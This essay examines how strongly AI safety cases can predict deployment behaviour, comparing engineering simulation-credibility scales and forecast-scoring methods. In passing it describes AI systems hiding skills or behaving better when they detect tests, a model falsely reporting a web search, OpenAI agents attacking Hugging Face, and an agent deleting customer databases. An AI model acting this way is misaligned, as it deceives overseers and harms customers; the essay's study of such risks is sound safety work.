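# How strongly safety cases for AI systems can claim to predict deployment behaviour

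## Safety cases and the predictions inside them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written them for decades, usually for a regulator who must approve the case before granting a licence. Since 2024 the practice has spread to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models. A developer must decide whether to release a system before anyone has seen it in ordinary use, and the safety case is meant to justify that decision. Much of the evidence comes from tests and simulations, but the decision depends on the system's deployment behaviour, meaning what it does in use after release, and how often.

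### Claim, argument and evidence

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides a case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property people want to be sure of, such as "this shutdown system is safe". The evidence is what they have found out about the system's design, development and tested behaviour. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

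Older methods of assurance did not include a written argument. A standard listed the evidence to produce, but not the drafting committee's reasoning. For example, DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. It still has an excellent record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software. But such a record is evidence only for systems that resemble the earlier ones, so the developer of a new kind of system has no comparable record to rely on.

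A safety case usually supports a large claim by dividing it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. In Rushby's example, engineers show that a component is safe on the ground, in the air and in the transition between the two. Concluding that the component is safe then assumes that it has no other mode of operation. If that assumption is false, the case can fail even though every test result is correct. Similarly, if a developer tests an AI system on coding, web research and email and concludes that it is safe, the conclusion assumes that customers will not give it some other kind of work.

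Arguments of this sort support a conclusion without proving it. Rushby notes that there is no generally accepted way to measure how strong that support is, so the verdict depends largely on the reviewer's judgement.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds scope as a separate component for AI systems, covering who can use the system, in what ways and with which safeguards. The paper's sketch of a safety case also has an expiry condition. The sketch allows a margin for a year of better prompting and tooling and for some further training, and the developer must write a new case once the system exceeds that margin.

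### From Windscale to frontier AI

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and 1965 legislation made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the approach a more general basis, arguing that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. After that, the approach spread mostly in response to disasters. An accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a release of dioxin followed at Seveso in Italy, after which the European Community began to require "safety reports" from hazardous sites. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli,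 Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) extends this history to the railways and to high-rise housing, where the requirement followed the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

Safety cases began to include an explicit argument because of computers. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers. Safety cases at the time were narratives about a plant's design, and the engineers found no good way to fit software into one. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an argument that connected the evidence to the safety goals.

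Safety cases are widely used, but it is hard to establish whether they improve safety. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change to safety cases, but this figure doesn't separate their effect from that of other things the industry did after 167 people died. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but concede that critics have found little robust evidence that they are effective. They also cite the review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise.

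The proposal to write such cases for advanced AI took shape in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories, the first being that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, announced a programme of safety case "sketches". It noted that Anthropic already planned to use safety cases for its more dangerous future models, and that Google DeepMind had included them as one of its levels of deployment safeguards. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those of the day. Anthropic published three sketches of its own for models that might sabotage the tests used on them, and judged that none fully succeeded.

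When a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, its developer can argue from capability alone, and the safety case need not predict what the model will choose to do. Buhl and colleagues expected that argument to be enough for 2024 systems. Once a model can do serious damage, the developer has to predict how it will behave, arguing either that safeguards will stop it or that it will not use the capability.

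OpenAI reached that position in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had barred deployment of highly capable models until the company had "sufficiently minimized" their risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The next month, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) records, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier run of this kind. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted the company's caveat that these guidelines did not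 extend to deployment. By 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour and a safety review before each new stage, and described these as requirements that slow its releases.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about frontier AI safety cases "nascent".

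### The forecast in "safe to deploy"

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent several thousand test tasks and sees no destructive action. Anyone can check the logs to confirm that the agent destroyed nothing in these runs. But the claim that the agent is safe to deploy is a prediction about different tasks, which different people will set later, in computer systems the developer has never seen. The test record supports that prediction only if the test tasks resemble the real ones in the respects that affect behaviour, the agent has similar tools and permissions in both places, and the released version, with its safeguards, is the same as the tested one or close enough. The test results don't establish these conditions, so the developer has to argue for them separately.

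Ordinary safety tests are a weak basis for predicting deployment behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains that most of them use handwritten, synthetic or deliberately tricky questions, because their designers want to find weaknesses. Such a test is good at showing that a fault exists, but it is a poor guide to how often users will meet the fault, because its questions are not representative of what users type. In a late-2026 article summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, OpenAI concedes that audits in which AI agents search for violations also do not show how often those violations occur in real use, and that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources.

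Unlike a steel beam, which bends the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring it, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and respond differently. Anthropic's sketches treat the deliberate form of this as a threat that the safety case must rule out, since a capable model might hide a skill or present better motives in testing than it would act on after release.

### How often, how sure, how bad

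"Very unlikely to cause serious harm" is a common summary of a safety assessment, but its meaning is unclear. It could mean that serious harm is rare, that the assessor is confident it will not happen, or that the usual consequences are slight. A safety case that does not distinguish frequency, confidence and severity cannot be checked.

Frequency, for instance the number of faults per million tasks, is a property of the system in its setting, while confidence depends on the evidence people have about that frequency. More testing can therefore raise confidence without changing the agent. If one team watches an agent for a hundred tasks and another watches it for a million, and neither sees a fault, both observe a frequency of zero, but the second team has far better grounds for calling faults rare.

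Severity is how bad the result is when the fault occurs, and it determines how rare the fault must be for people to accept it. Under aviation rules, the worse the outcome of a failure, the less probable it must be. A failure that could prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. Designers need separate evidence that an aircraft meets this requirement, because the severity of a crash doesn't indicate how likely one is.

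Buhl and colleagues treat probability, severity and confidence as separate quantities. Their sample objective for an AI system counts a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The developer's confidence that the system meets this objective is separate, and they want confidence stated for every claim in the argument. Anthropic would also ideally have a safety case end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, though its sketches leave the numbers blank.

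The distinction is harder to draw for events this rare. A figure like "one in ten million a year" has to come from a chain of reasoning about the system, because nobody has ten million years of records, even though it reads like a frequency. Doubt about that reasoning does not show in the figure unless the safety case states it.

### Verification and validation

"Model" has two senses in this field. An AI model is the trained network that a developer wants to release. A predictive model is a simplified description of something, often in equations, that people use to work out how the real thing will behave. A simulation runs such a description, or a mock-up of the real setting, and produces outcomes that people can count or measure.

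Verification means checking that the builders made what they specified. Validation means comparing the output of a model or simulation with the real system to judge whether it is accurate enough for its intended use. Engineers verify a computer simulation of an aircraft wing under load by confirming that the program solves its equations correctly, perhaps on a simple beam whose bending they can calculate by hand. They validate it by loading a real wing and comparing the measured bend with the simulated one. A program that solves its equations correctly can still mispredict how the wing bends if the equations leave something out. Similarly, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident due to faulty code, but he adds that investigators had traced some to faulty requirements, meaning that the software met a specification that was itself wrong.

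OpenAI's deployment simulation is an example from AI. As The Decoder describes it, researchers take real, anonymised conversations that users had with an earlier model, keep the history intact, and let an unreleased model write the next reply. They then count how often a given kind of misbehaviour appears and use the count as a forecast. Verification here means checking, for example, that the program replays each conversation in full, calls the right version of the model and labels the replies correctly. Validation has to wait until the model is public, when the researchers run the same count on real traffic and see how far the forecast was off.

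A successful validation holds only for the use and conditions that the comparison covered. Accurate forecasts for chat conversations are little evidence that forecasts will be accurate for an agent with permission to alter a company's files. Several engineering standards use considerations like this to define credibility levels for simulations.

### An agent with two faults

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company plans to release an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a code runner and access to files. Customers will give it 10 million tasks a month, or 120 million a year.

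The agent's common fault is that it sometimes misreports which tool it used. The Decoder reports a real case in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator and told users that it had run a web search. A single false report of this kind does little damage, but a customer who relies on the agent's account of its own work has reason to care how often they occur.

The severe fault is an unauthorised destructive action, such as deleting a customer's database. The company does not know whether the agent will ever do this, but has decided to tolerate at most one such action a year, as a long-run average. At 120 million tasks a year, that is about 8 per billion tasks. The company based this limit on how bad it thinks the outcome is, so the limit would be the same if it had run no tests.

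The company's safety case covers this agent with these tools, permissions and monitors. One claim is that destructive actions will occur in no more than about 8 of every billion tasks, and another gives a figure for misreported tools. The evidence is what the company can gather before release from tests, replayed tasks and statistical models. The argument has to show why that evidence supports predictions about a year of real work.

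## How engineering standards grade simulation evidence

Managers who must act on a simulation's results often don't know how far to trust them, though the engineer who built it usually has a fair idea. The managers also seldom have time to read the equations. To help them, several engineering bodies have published scales that give a simulation a credibility level, which is a grade that reflects its purpose or the checks behind it. These scales were written for car parts, spacecraft, physics codes and artificial societies, but a company that forecasts an AI agent's behaviour also has to explain to a decision-maker what the forecast can be used for.

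### Four levels by purpose

The newest of these scales appears in *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), published by prostep ivip, an association of manufacturers, software suppliers and research groups. Its members Bosch and ZF, both car-parts makers, wrote the paper with UNITY, another member. They begin by complaining that companies repeat physical tests even when a reliable simulation has already shown the result. In one case, engineers had calculated how a steering system would bear an overload, but the company still ran the physical test because the simulation report did not end with "requirements met" or "requirements not met".

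The paper defines four levels, each by what people may use the simulation for.

Level 1, "Trend Behavior", is for comparing alternative designs early in development. The results must describe each design well enough to keep the risk of choosing the wrong one manageable. They need little numerical accuracy, and the paper rules out using them to show that a product meets its requirements.

Level 2, "Quantitative Predictions", is for working out the main design parameters before anyone builds a prototype. The predictions, together with other engineering information, must be good enough that people can expect the prototype to pass its tests, which still take place.

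Level 3, "Design Evaluation", is for forecasts reliable enough to let a company run fewer physical tests. Engineers must have validated the results "with statistical proof for the main working range of the product".

Level 4, "Virtual Product Verification & Validation", applies when simulation entirely replaces the physical test of a requirement. The simulation has to cover the full working range, and engineers must analyse how uncertainty in the most relevant parameters and inputs affects the result.

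As the level rises, fewer physical tests remain to catch the simulation's mistakes. A wrong prediction at Level 2 shows up when the prototype fails on the test bench, but at Level 4 the customer may be the first to find out. By this measure, a company that releases an AI agent based on simulation alone is using the simulation for a Level 4 purpose, whatever checks it has done. A company that first gives the agent to a few hundred customers and monitors the results is closer to Level 3.

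Each level has minimum requirements under four factors. The first, process maturity, is how structured and traceable the work is. Level 3, for instance, requires a plan for verification and validation, and Level 4 adds data management that lets others reproduce the results. The second factor is verification. The third combines validation with uncertainty quantification, and includes the Level 3 requirement for statistical proof. The fourth is people's qualifications, which the paper leaves to each company. It also doesn't prescribe how to meet the other three. At ZF, an individual expert may verify a low-level simulation alone, but a higher level needs a formal plan. A board of test, simulation and product experts then checks the assessment before anyone can use the simulation to release a product.

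The paper's worked example is a small DC motor for a car window. An engineer choosing a motor from data sheets needs a yes-or-no answer on whether it can reach the required speed in the required time. A wrong choice would take about three weeks to discover and cost about €20,000. prostep ivip assigns the task to Level 2. It accepts that the simulation meets the requirements because its type is "proven and well established" for such tasks, though the engineer still has to verify and document the choice. A very simple simulation can therefore reach Level 2, and simple models also take less effort to verify.

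The motor prediction gets its level because the method has a record on similar jobs, even though there is no estimate of how far off the predicted speed might be. That is reasonable when the component is familiar and a mistake would cost €20,000. Methods for forecasting the behaviour of a new kind of AI agent have a much shorter record.

The same level can also require very different amounts of work. prostep ivip compares a steering rod, which could kill someone if it broke, with a windscreen wiper arm, which a simple monitor can protect from overload. Engineers use simulation to evaluate both designs, so both simulations need Level 3, but the steering rod simulation needs a far more detailed study of the loads.

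### NASA's scale from 0 to 4

NASA often builds only one spacecraft of a kind and can seldom test it where it will operate, so its engineers depend on models more than engineers in most industries do, as NASA (2026) explains in a revised handbook to its modelling standard. The standard dates from the years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), grades eleven factors from 0 to 4.

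Five of the factors cover the simulation's development, including the origin of its data, its verification and its validation. The other six cover a particular use of the simulation, including how closely that use resembles earlier ones and how well the analysts understand the uncertainty in the results. A 0 means "insufficient evidence", so a good simulation that nobody has checked also gets a 0.

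Slightly shortened, the levels for validation and uncertainty are these:

| Level | Validation | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results compare favourably with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs and across the whole domain of operation | Statistical analysis of the uncertainty in all outputs, after rigorous and validated propagation of all known sources |
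| 3 | Results compare favourably with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and across a significant part of the domain | Numerical estimates of uncertainty for most outputs, after propagation of all known sources |
| 2 | Results compare favourably with measurements on a representative system, for at least some important outputs and at points within the domain | Most sources identified and expressed in numbers, with simplified propagation to the outputs |
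| 1 | The problem is clear and the conceptual model addresses it correctly | Sources of input uncertainty identified and described in words, with no account of their effect on the outputs |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

Propagation means working out how uncertainty in inputs spreads to outputs. Analysts often do this by running the simulation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. For validation levels 2 to 4, NASA also accepts a comparison with a more detailed simulation in place of measurements, if that simulation meets the same level.

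NASA's minimum for "compare favourably" is only that the uncertainty intervals around the simulated and measured results overlap. Suppose a company forecasts 20 to 60 misreported tools per 100,000 tasks and later measures 55 to 65. The intervals overlap, although their midpoints are 40 and 60. A wider forecast of 5 to 200 would have passed more easily. NASA therefore requires each project to define specific criteria for a favourable comparison, and a reader who sees only the grade doesn't know how strict those criteria were.

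NASA assigns a simulation a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA also advises against combining grades for different factors, because the factors are largely independent and a 4 for verification cannot make up for a 1 for validation.

A single validation grade can still hide a gap. Suppose the simulation of the invented AI agent predicts misreported tools well, but the company has never observed a destructive action and so cannot check the simulation's forecast of those. The simulation can earn a 2, which requires favourable comparisons for only some of the important outputs, but not a 3, which requires them for all. Someone who sees only "validation: 2" in the safety case will not learn that the evidence concerns the less serious fault. NASA recognises that each output may have its own domain of validation, and a safety case would do well to grade each fault separately.

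### Maturity of the work and agreement with the data

William Oberkampf, Martin Pilch and Timothy Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories published the Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. It grades the modelling effort from 0 to 3 on six elements:

- how faithfully the simulation represents the object and its geometry
- how faithfully it represents the physics and materials
- code verification, the search for programming errors
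- solution verification, the search for numerical errors in the calculation
- validation against measurements
- uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis

At level 0, the modellers rely mostly on their own judgement. Level 1 calls for some informal assessment, level 2 for some formal assessment with internal review, and level 3 for formal assessment that independent reviewers have examined. For validation, level 3 means the team has measured the simulation's accuracy for all important outputs, under conditions directly relevant to the application.

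The Sandia model's grades deliberately don't cover whether the predictions are accurate enough for the job, so a team can do all this and earn a high grade for a simulation that is wrong by a factor of three. The grade then reflects that the team knows how large the error is. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, calls this model and NASA's Credibility Assessment Scale "use case specific" because their grades apply to one product, one requirement and one use.

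In 1994, Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein proposed a different kind of scale for agent-based models, in which many simulated people or firms follow rules and interact. The scale grades how closely a model's output matches the world. At level 0, the model is a caricature of reality. At level 1, it agrees qualitatively with large-scale patterns, such as the general shape of an income distribution. At level 2, it matches those patterns numerically. At level 3, it also matches the behaviour of individual agents numerically.

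The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for AI forecasts because a simulation can get a total right for the wrong reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's customers give it equal amounts of coding and research work. The simulation predicts 2 misreported tools per 1,000 coding tasks and 8 per 1,000 research tasks, an average of 5. The true rates are the reverse, so the average is still 5 and the forecast looks correct. Then more programmers sign up and coding rises to 80% of the work. The simulation now predicts 3.2 misreports per 1,000 tasks, but the true rate is 6.8. Checking the rate for each type of task would have exposed the error before the mix of tasks changed.

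### One simulation, several grades

These scales grade different things. prostep ivip starts from the simulation's purpose and uses it to decide which checks the simulation needs. The Sandia model grades the maturity of the work. Axtell and Epstein grade agreement with data, and NASA's factors cover both agreement with data and the quality of the process.

A single study can therefore earn very different grades. Suppose a team replays past tasks to forecast how often the agent will misreport a tool. Independent reviewers examine every step, and the team documents the simulation's accuracy on all the important outputs, so the work deserves a 3 on the Sandia scale. But the documented accuracy is poor. The simulation ranks task types correctly by how troublesome they are but gets the rates wrong by a factor of three, which is about level 1 on Axtell and Epstein's scale. If the company uses the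 forecast as its only reason to release the agent, it needs a simulation fit for prostep ivip's Level 4.

A reviewer therefore learns very little from the claim "Our simulation is at Level 3" unless the safety case names the scale. On prostep ivip's scale, Level 3 means that the company can reduce its physical tests, while on the Sandia scale it means that independent reviewers have examined the work.

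### Matching the rigour to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for simulations of medical devices that adapts several ideas from the NASA standard. Under V&V 40, the rigour a simulation needs rises with the risk of relying on it. The modeller first states the question the simulation will help answer and the simulation's exact role in answering it. The risk depends on how much the simulation influences the decision relative to other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision. The modeller then sets verification and validation goals to match that risk.

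For example, a manufacturer might simulate two designs of a heart valve to decide which to test on the bench. An error in the simulation would waste some time. If the simulation replaced the bench test, the same error could put a faulty valve in a patient, so the same code and equations would need much more checking.

NASA applies the idea with a five-by-five grid of influence and consequence. Influence runs from negligible, where there are ample observations of the real system, to controlling, where the simulation is the only information available. Consequence runs from negligible to catastrophic. The highest-risk combinations are red and are clear candidates for the full standard. For yellow combinations, project management and NASA's technical authority decide together whether to apply it. For green ones, there is no pressing reason to do so.

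The forecasts of the AI agent's two faults have different colours on the grid. Before release, there are no observations of the new agent in ordinary use. Under NASA's table, the simulation's influence is therefore significant if the company has ample records of a similar older agent, and controlling if it has no other information. NASA counts the irrecoverable destruction of equipment as catastrophic, and the loss of a customer's database without a backup would be comparable, so the forecast of destructive actions is red in either case. If the company rates a misreported tool as a minor consequence, the forecast of misreporting is yellow.

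The company may be unable to achieve the rigour the rule requires for a decision. The severe fault needs the strictest validation, but the company has the fewest observations of it to validate against. A mechanical engineer in this position can often pay for another physical test, whereas an AI developer may need an impractical number of tests or have to delay the release.

### A grade does not give the size of the error

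All these levels are ordinal, meaning they rank simulations without measuring how much better one is than another. A NASA 4 is not twice as good as a 2, and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4, so an average of such grades has no clear meaning.

A more serious criticism is that a credibility level doesn't measure how wrong a prediction is likely to be. Suppose two companies each forecast 50 misreported tools per 100,000 tasks, and both safety cases list a validation grade of 3 for the simulation. The first company accepted its simulation only after earlier forecasts had come within 10% of the observed rate, while the second accepted errors of up to a factor of three. If past accuracy holds, the first can expect a true rate of roughly 45 to 55, and the second a rate anywhere from 17 to 150.

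These scales are meant to inform decision-makers about rigour. prostep ivip wants a common language for managers and engineers. NASA encourages managers to set a target for each factor so that developers know where to put their effort and any shortfall is easy to see and discuss. NASA also wants the uncertainty of the results reported alongside the credibility grades, so a manager who receives the full report also gets an error estimate. prostep ivip argues that a known error margin matters more than a detailed simulation.

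This is a fair defence of the scales, but it also means that a grade cannot replace a predictive bound. To support its claim about destructive actions, the company in the example needs to calculate a number with a stated confidence. A credibility level can help a reviewer judge how carefully people did the calculation. Even at NASA's top level for uncertainty, analysts propagate uncertainty only from "all known sources", so the resulting interval leaves out any source of error nobody thought of.

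### NASA's advice on AI models

The 2026 handbook adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models. The guidance is mostly about AI used to make predictions, such as a neural network trained to imitate a slow physics simulation but run faster. NASA says that relying on AI models for decisions creates additional risks. It expects the standard to work in most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, and wants engineers to assess such a model's credibility and risk much as they would for any other simulation. The standard is less applicable to chatbots, image generators and voice transcribers that only support the work.

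NASA suggests judging an AI model's credibility much like that of other statistical models. Engineers should be able to explain where the training data came from and what choices they made in building and training the model. They should then test it on data independent of the training data. The handbook puts particular weight on the data:

- There should be enough to fit every parameter with the confidence the application needs.
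- The data should include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.
- Engineers should look for coincidental patterns that the network might have learned.
- The data should not be so clean that the network fails on noisy real inputs.

A network that is too small cannot reproduce the range of real responses, and one that is too large may learn patterns that arose by chance.

Outsiders often cannot carry out these checks. NASA notes that even developers of "open" AI models frequently release only the weights, the numbers that training produced, and keep the training data private. This may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

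In a safety case for an AI agent, the agent corresponds to NASA's spacecraft because it is the real system whose behaviour the company wants to predict. NASA's guidance applies most directly to any AI models inside the simulation, such as a language model that plays the customer, imitates a tool or labels the agent's replies. Some of these resemble what NASA calls surrogate models, which stand in for a slower or more detailed simulation. NASA warns that a surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limitations of the simulation behind it and adds its own. Similarly, if a language model imitates a company's file system and never returns an error message, the test can't show how the agent reacts to errors.

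### Which assumptions an AI model meets

Engineers developed these scales for systems that they could measure, whose physics they largely understood and whose design stayed fairly stable. AI models only partly meet these assumptions.

An engineer can predict how a wing will bend under an untested load because the equations of elasticity have worked for many other structures. NASA's validation scale reflects the importance of this kind of understanding, since a simulation cannot score above 1 until its conceptual model is sound. No comparable theory lets a developer calculate from a language model's weights whether it will delete a file. However, the developer can run the actual agent in the simulation, whereas a car maker has to describe a steering rod in equations. The simulation then needs to represent only the customers, files and tools around the agent. The developer can count what the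 agent does without a theory of why, and NASA's standard covers models fitted to data without any physics. But without a theory, the developer has little justification for extending the results to tasks unlike those tested.

An AI agent is only partly stable. The weights of a released model stay fixed until the company changes them, and the company can keep an exact copy of the version it tested. In this respect software is more stable than a steering rod, which wears. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and monitors, which the company may change after release, and on customers, who find new uses for it. Cars have a similar problem, because frequent software updates make it harder to establish a simulation's credibility, and prostep ivip has left this problem for future work. None of NASA's eleven factors covers a system that behaves differently when it recognises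 a test, because a spacecraft doesn't react to being in a simulator.

Reference data from the real system are the hardest to get before release. The company may have millions of records of an older agent. If that agent counts as a representative system, good agreement with its records might earn the simulation a 2 for validation on NASA's scale. A limited trial of the new agent with real customers could support a 3. A 4 needs measurements from ordinary use, which come too late for the release decision but can still improve the company's forecast for its next agent.

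This is a practical way to build up evidence about misreported tools. At 50 misreports per 100,000 tasks and 10 million tasks a month, the company would have about 5,000 cases to compare with its forecast after the first month. But if destructive actions occur at the tolerated rate of one a year, a year of use might produce one case or none. Because real accidents are rare, aircraft makers test a spare wing until it breaks. A developer can similarly provoke an agent into destroying a mock database, but the result does not show how often the agent would destroy a real one in ordinary work.

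## What each strength of claim asserts and what would refute it

A claim about a deployment rate can be a possibility claim, a trend claim, a rate estimate or a predictive bound. A possibility claim is the weakest of these, and provoking an agent into destroying a mock database supports at most a claim of this kind. This division organizes distinctions that existing scales draw differently, and is not itself a published standard. For example, prostep ivip also separates trends from quantitative predictions, but according to what a company uses them for.

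The closest published scale comes from climate science. Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai (2005) proposed it in *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments* so that experts would claim no more than their evidence supports. Experts give a full probability distribution for a quantity if they can defend one. If not, they step down to bounds, then to an order of magnitude, then to an expected direction of change. Below that, they say that the change could go either way, or that they know almost nothing. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) contains a similar scale for the UN climate panel's authors. Neither scale has a level for claiming only that something can happen, which AI developers need because they design so many of their tests to find faults.

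### The four forms

Let r be the deployment rate of one specified fault, the share of real tasks in which it occurs, for a stated product and period. Let r₀ be the same rate for the older agent.

A possibility claim asserts that r > 0. One confirmed case in real use establishes it and refutes the opposite claim, r = 0. A case in a test does so only if the same circumstances can arise after release, which they can't if the test gave the agent permissions that no customer will grant. To refute a possibility claim, the company would have to show that the destructive action is impossible, perhaps because the agent has no write access to any database. A million tasks without such an action wouldn't be enough, because the rate could still be one in a billion. A possibility claim is reason enough to add a safeguard or to start counting how often a fault occurs, but it cannot justify a release, because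 there could be one case or thousands.

A trend claim is that r < r₀ or that r > r₀. A rate that stays the same or moves the other way refutes it, unless chance variation in the counts could explain the result. A trend claim can support a choice between two versions of an agent, or extra monitoring for a fault that is likely to grow. It cannot by itself show that an agent meets an absolute threshold. If the company tolerates 10 misreported tools per 100,000 tasks, a fall from 40 to 30 still leaves the rate at three times the limit. A trend claim helps with a threshold only if the old agent already met it, and the company needs a sound measurement of the old rate to establish that.

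A rate estimate is a claim that the realised rate r will be close to the forecast p. The two will almost certainly differ slightly, and nobody would count a realised rate of 20.3 against a forecast of 20. The estimate becomes refutable once the developer states a tolerance, for instance that r will lie within a factor of two of p. Kandlikar and colleagues advise experts who know a value only to a factor of two to report it that way. Estimates are useful for planning. For example, at 10 million tasks a month, a rate of 20 misreports per 100,000 tasks means 2,000 misreports a month, which is enough to decide how many people should handle complaints. An estimate alone cannot show that a rate will stay under a limit, because its error has no guaranteed bound.

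A predictive bound has the form P(a ≤ r ≤ b) ≥ 1 − α under stated conditions, where α is 0.1 for 90% confidence. A ceiling is a bound without the lower limit a. An outcome outside the range refutes the range, but not necessarily the stated confidence, since 90% ranges should miss about one time in ten. If the company gives the agent a new tool after making the forecast, the conditions no longer hold, so a miss doesn't refute the forecast. The developer therefore has to list the conditions in advance, or it could blame any miss on a change in conditions. Of the four forms, only a bound can support by itself a claim that a fault will stay below a threshold.

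The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) advises decision-makers and analysts to agree on how the results will be used before starting the analysis, because a conservative bound takes different work from a full study of uncertainty. One of its examples is the American nuclear stockpile, which the weapons laboratories have had to assess without test explosions since 1992. They calculate the margin between expected performance and the acceptable limit, then divide it by the uncertainty. For an AI system, if the limit for misreported tools is 50 per 100,000 and the forecast is 20, give or take 15, the margin is 30, twice the uncertainty. With a limit of 35, the ratio drops to one, and the company would have to reduce either the fault or the uncertainty. The Council warns that modifying a system can add uncertainty, because the modified system is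 further from the tested one.

### One forecast, four results

Suppose the old agent misreports its tools in 40 of every 100,000 tasks. Before releasing a new agent, the company uses one simulation to make four statements about it. After release, the new agent misreports its tools in 30 of every 100,000 tasks.

| Statement before release (per 100,000 tasks) | Result at a realised rate of 30 |
|---|---|
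| The rate will fall from 40 | Holds |
| The rate will be 20 | Wrong by a factor of 1.5 |
| The rate will be between 15 and 27 | Fails |
| The rate will be no more than 35 | Holds |

The company could truthfully say that it predicted the improvement, and a critic could truthfully reply that the fault was 50% more common than forecast. If the company can wait for the results before choosing which statement to publish, the forecast will usually look good.

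These results treat 30 misreports per 100,000 tasks as the true rate. If the company checked only 100,000 tasks and found 30 misreports, the true rate could be from about 20 to 43 per 100,000, at 95% confidence. The company could not be sure that the rate had fallen, or that it lay outside the predicted range of 15 to 27. If the company checked all 10 million tasks from the first month, the uncertainty would shrink to about one misreport per 100,000 in either direction.

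### Scoring trends and estimates

The simplest score for trend claims is the share of directions the forecaster got right. In the OpenAI study of replayed conversations, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use this score mainly for faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This leaves out small changes, whose direction may be due to chance. But nobody knows when making a forecast which faults will change that much, and the cutoff would exclude the fall from 40 to 30, a factor of 1.33. If most faults become rarer with each new model, a forecaster can also score well by always predicting a fall.

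Williams and colleagues measure the error of an estimate by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half the true rate and a forecast of double both have an error of 2. If no faults have been observed, this would mean dividing by zero. They therefore calculate the rate for K faults in N tasks as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which gives about 0.5 per 100,000 when there are no faults in 100,000 tasks.

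Their formal tests use the log-likelihood, because the multiplicative error is awkward to test statistically. For K faults in N tasks it is

K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)

which is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. A higher value is better. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true rate.

Any forecast also has to beat the guess that nothing will change, which anyone with the old agent's records can make without further work. In the example, this guess is 40 misreports per 100,000 tasks, which is off by a factor of 1.33. The company's simulation correctly predicted a fall, but its figure of 20 is off by a factor of 1.5. The log-likelihood gives the same ranking: if 100,000 tasks contain 30 misreports, the no-change guess made that count about 2.2 times as probable as the simulation did. OpenAI's simulation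 also did not beat the no-change guess overall in the company's registered test on GPT-5.4. However, the no-change guess can never predict that a fault will get worse, so a forecast that only matches it on average may still be useful if it is more accurate for the faults that change.

Neither score penalises underestimates more than overestimates, although underestimates are usually worse for a safety decision. For rare faults, the log-likelihood even penalises overestimates more. If the true rate is 30 per 100,000, a forecast of 60 scores worse than a forecast of 15. The log-likelihood also gives common faults far more weight. An error of a factor of two lowers it about 100 times as much for a fault that occurs 100 times per 100,000 tasks as for one that occurs once. A good average across many faults can therefore hide poor forecasts of the rare ones.

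### Why coverage needs many forecasts

Kandlikar and colleagues remind experts that a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should miss the outcome about 10% of the time, and not much more or less. If the company gave its range of 15 to 27 with 90% confidence, the failure may be the one miss in ten that it should expect. Checking the stated confidence requires measuring coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the outcome.

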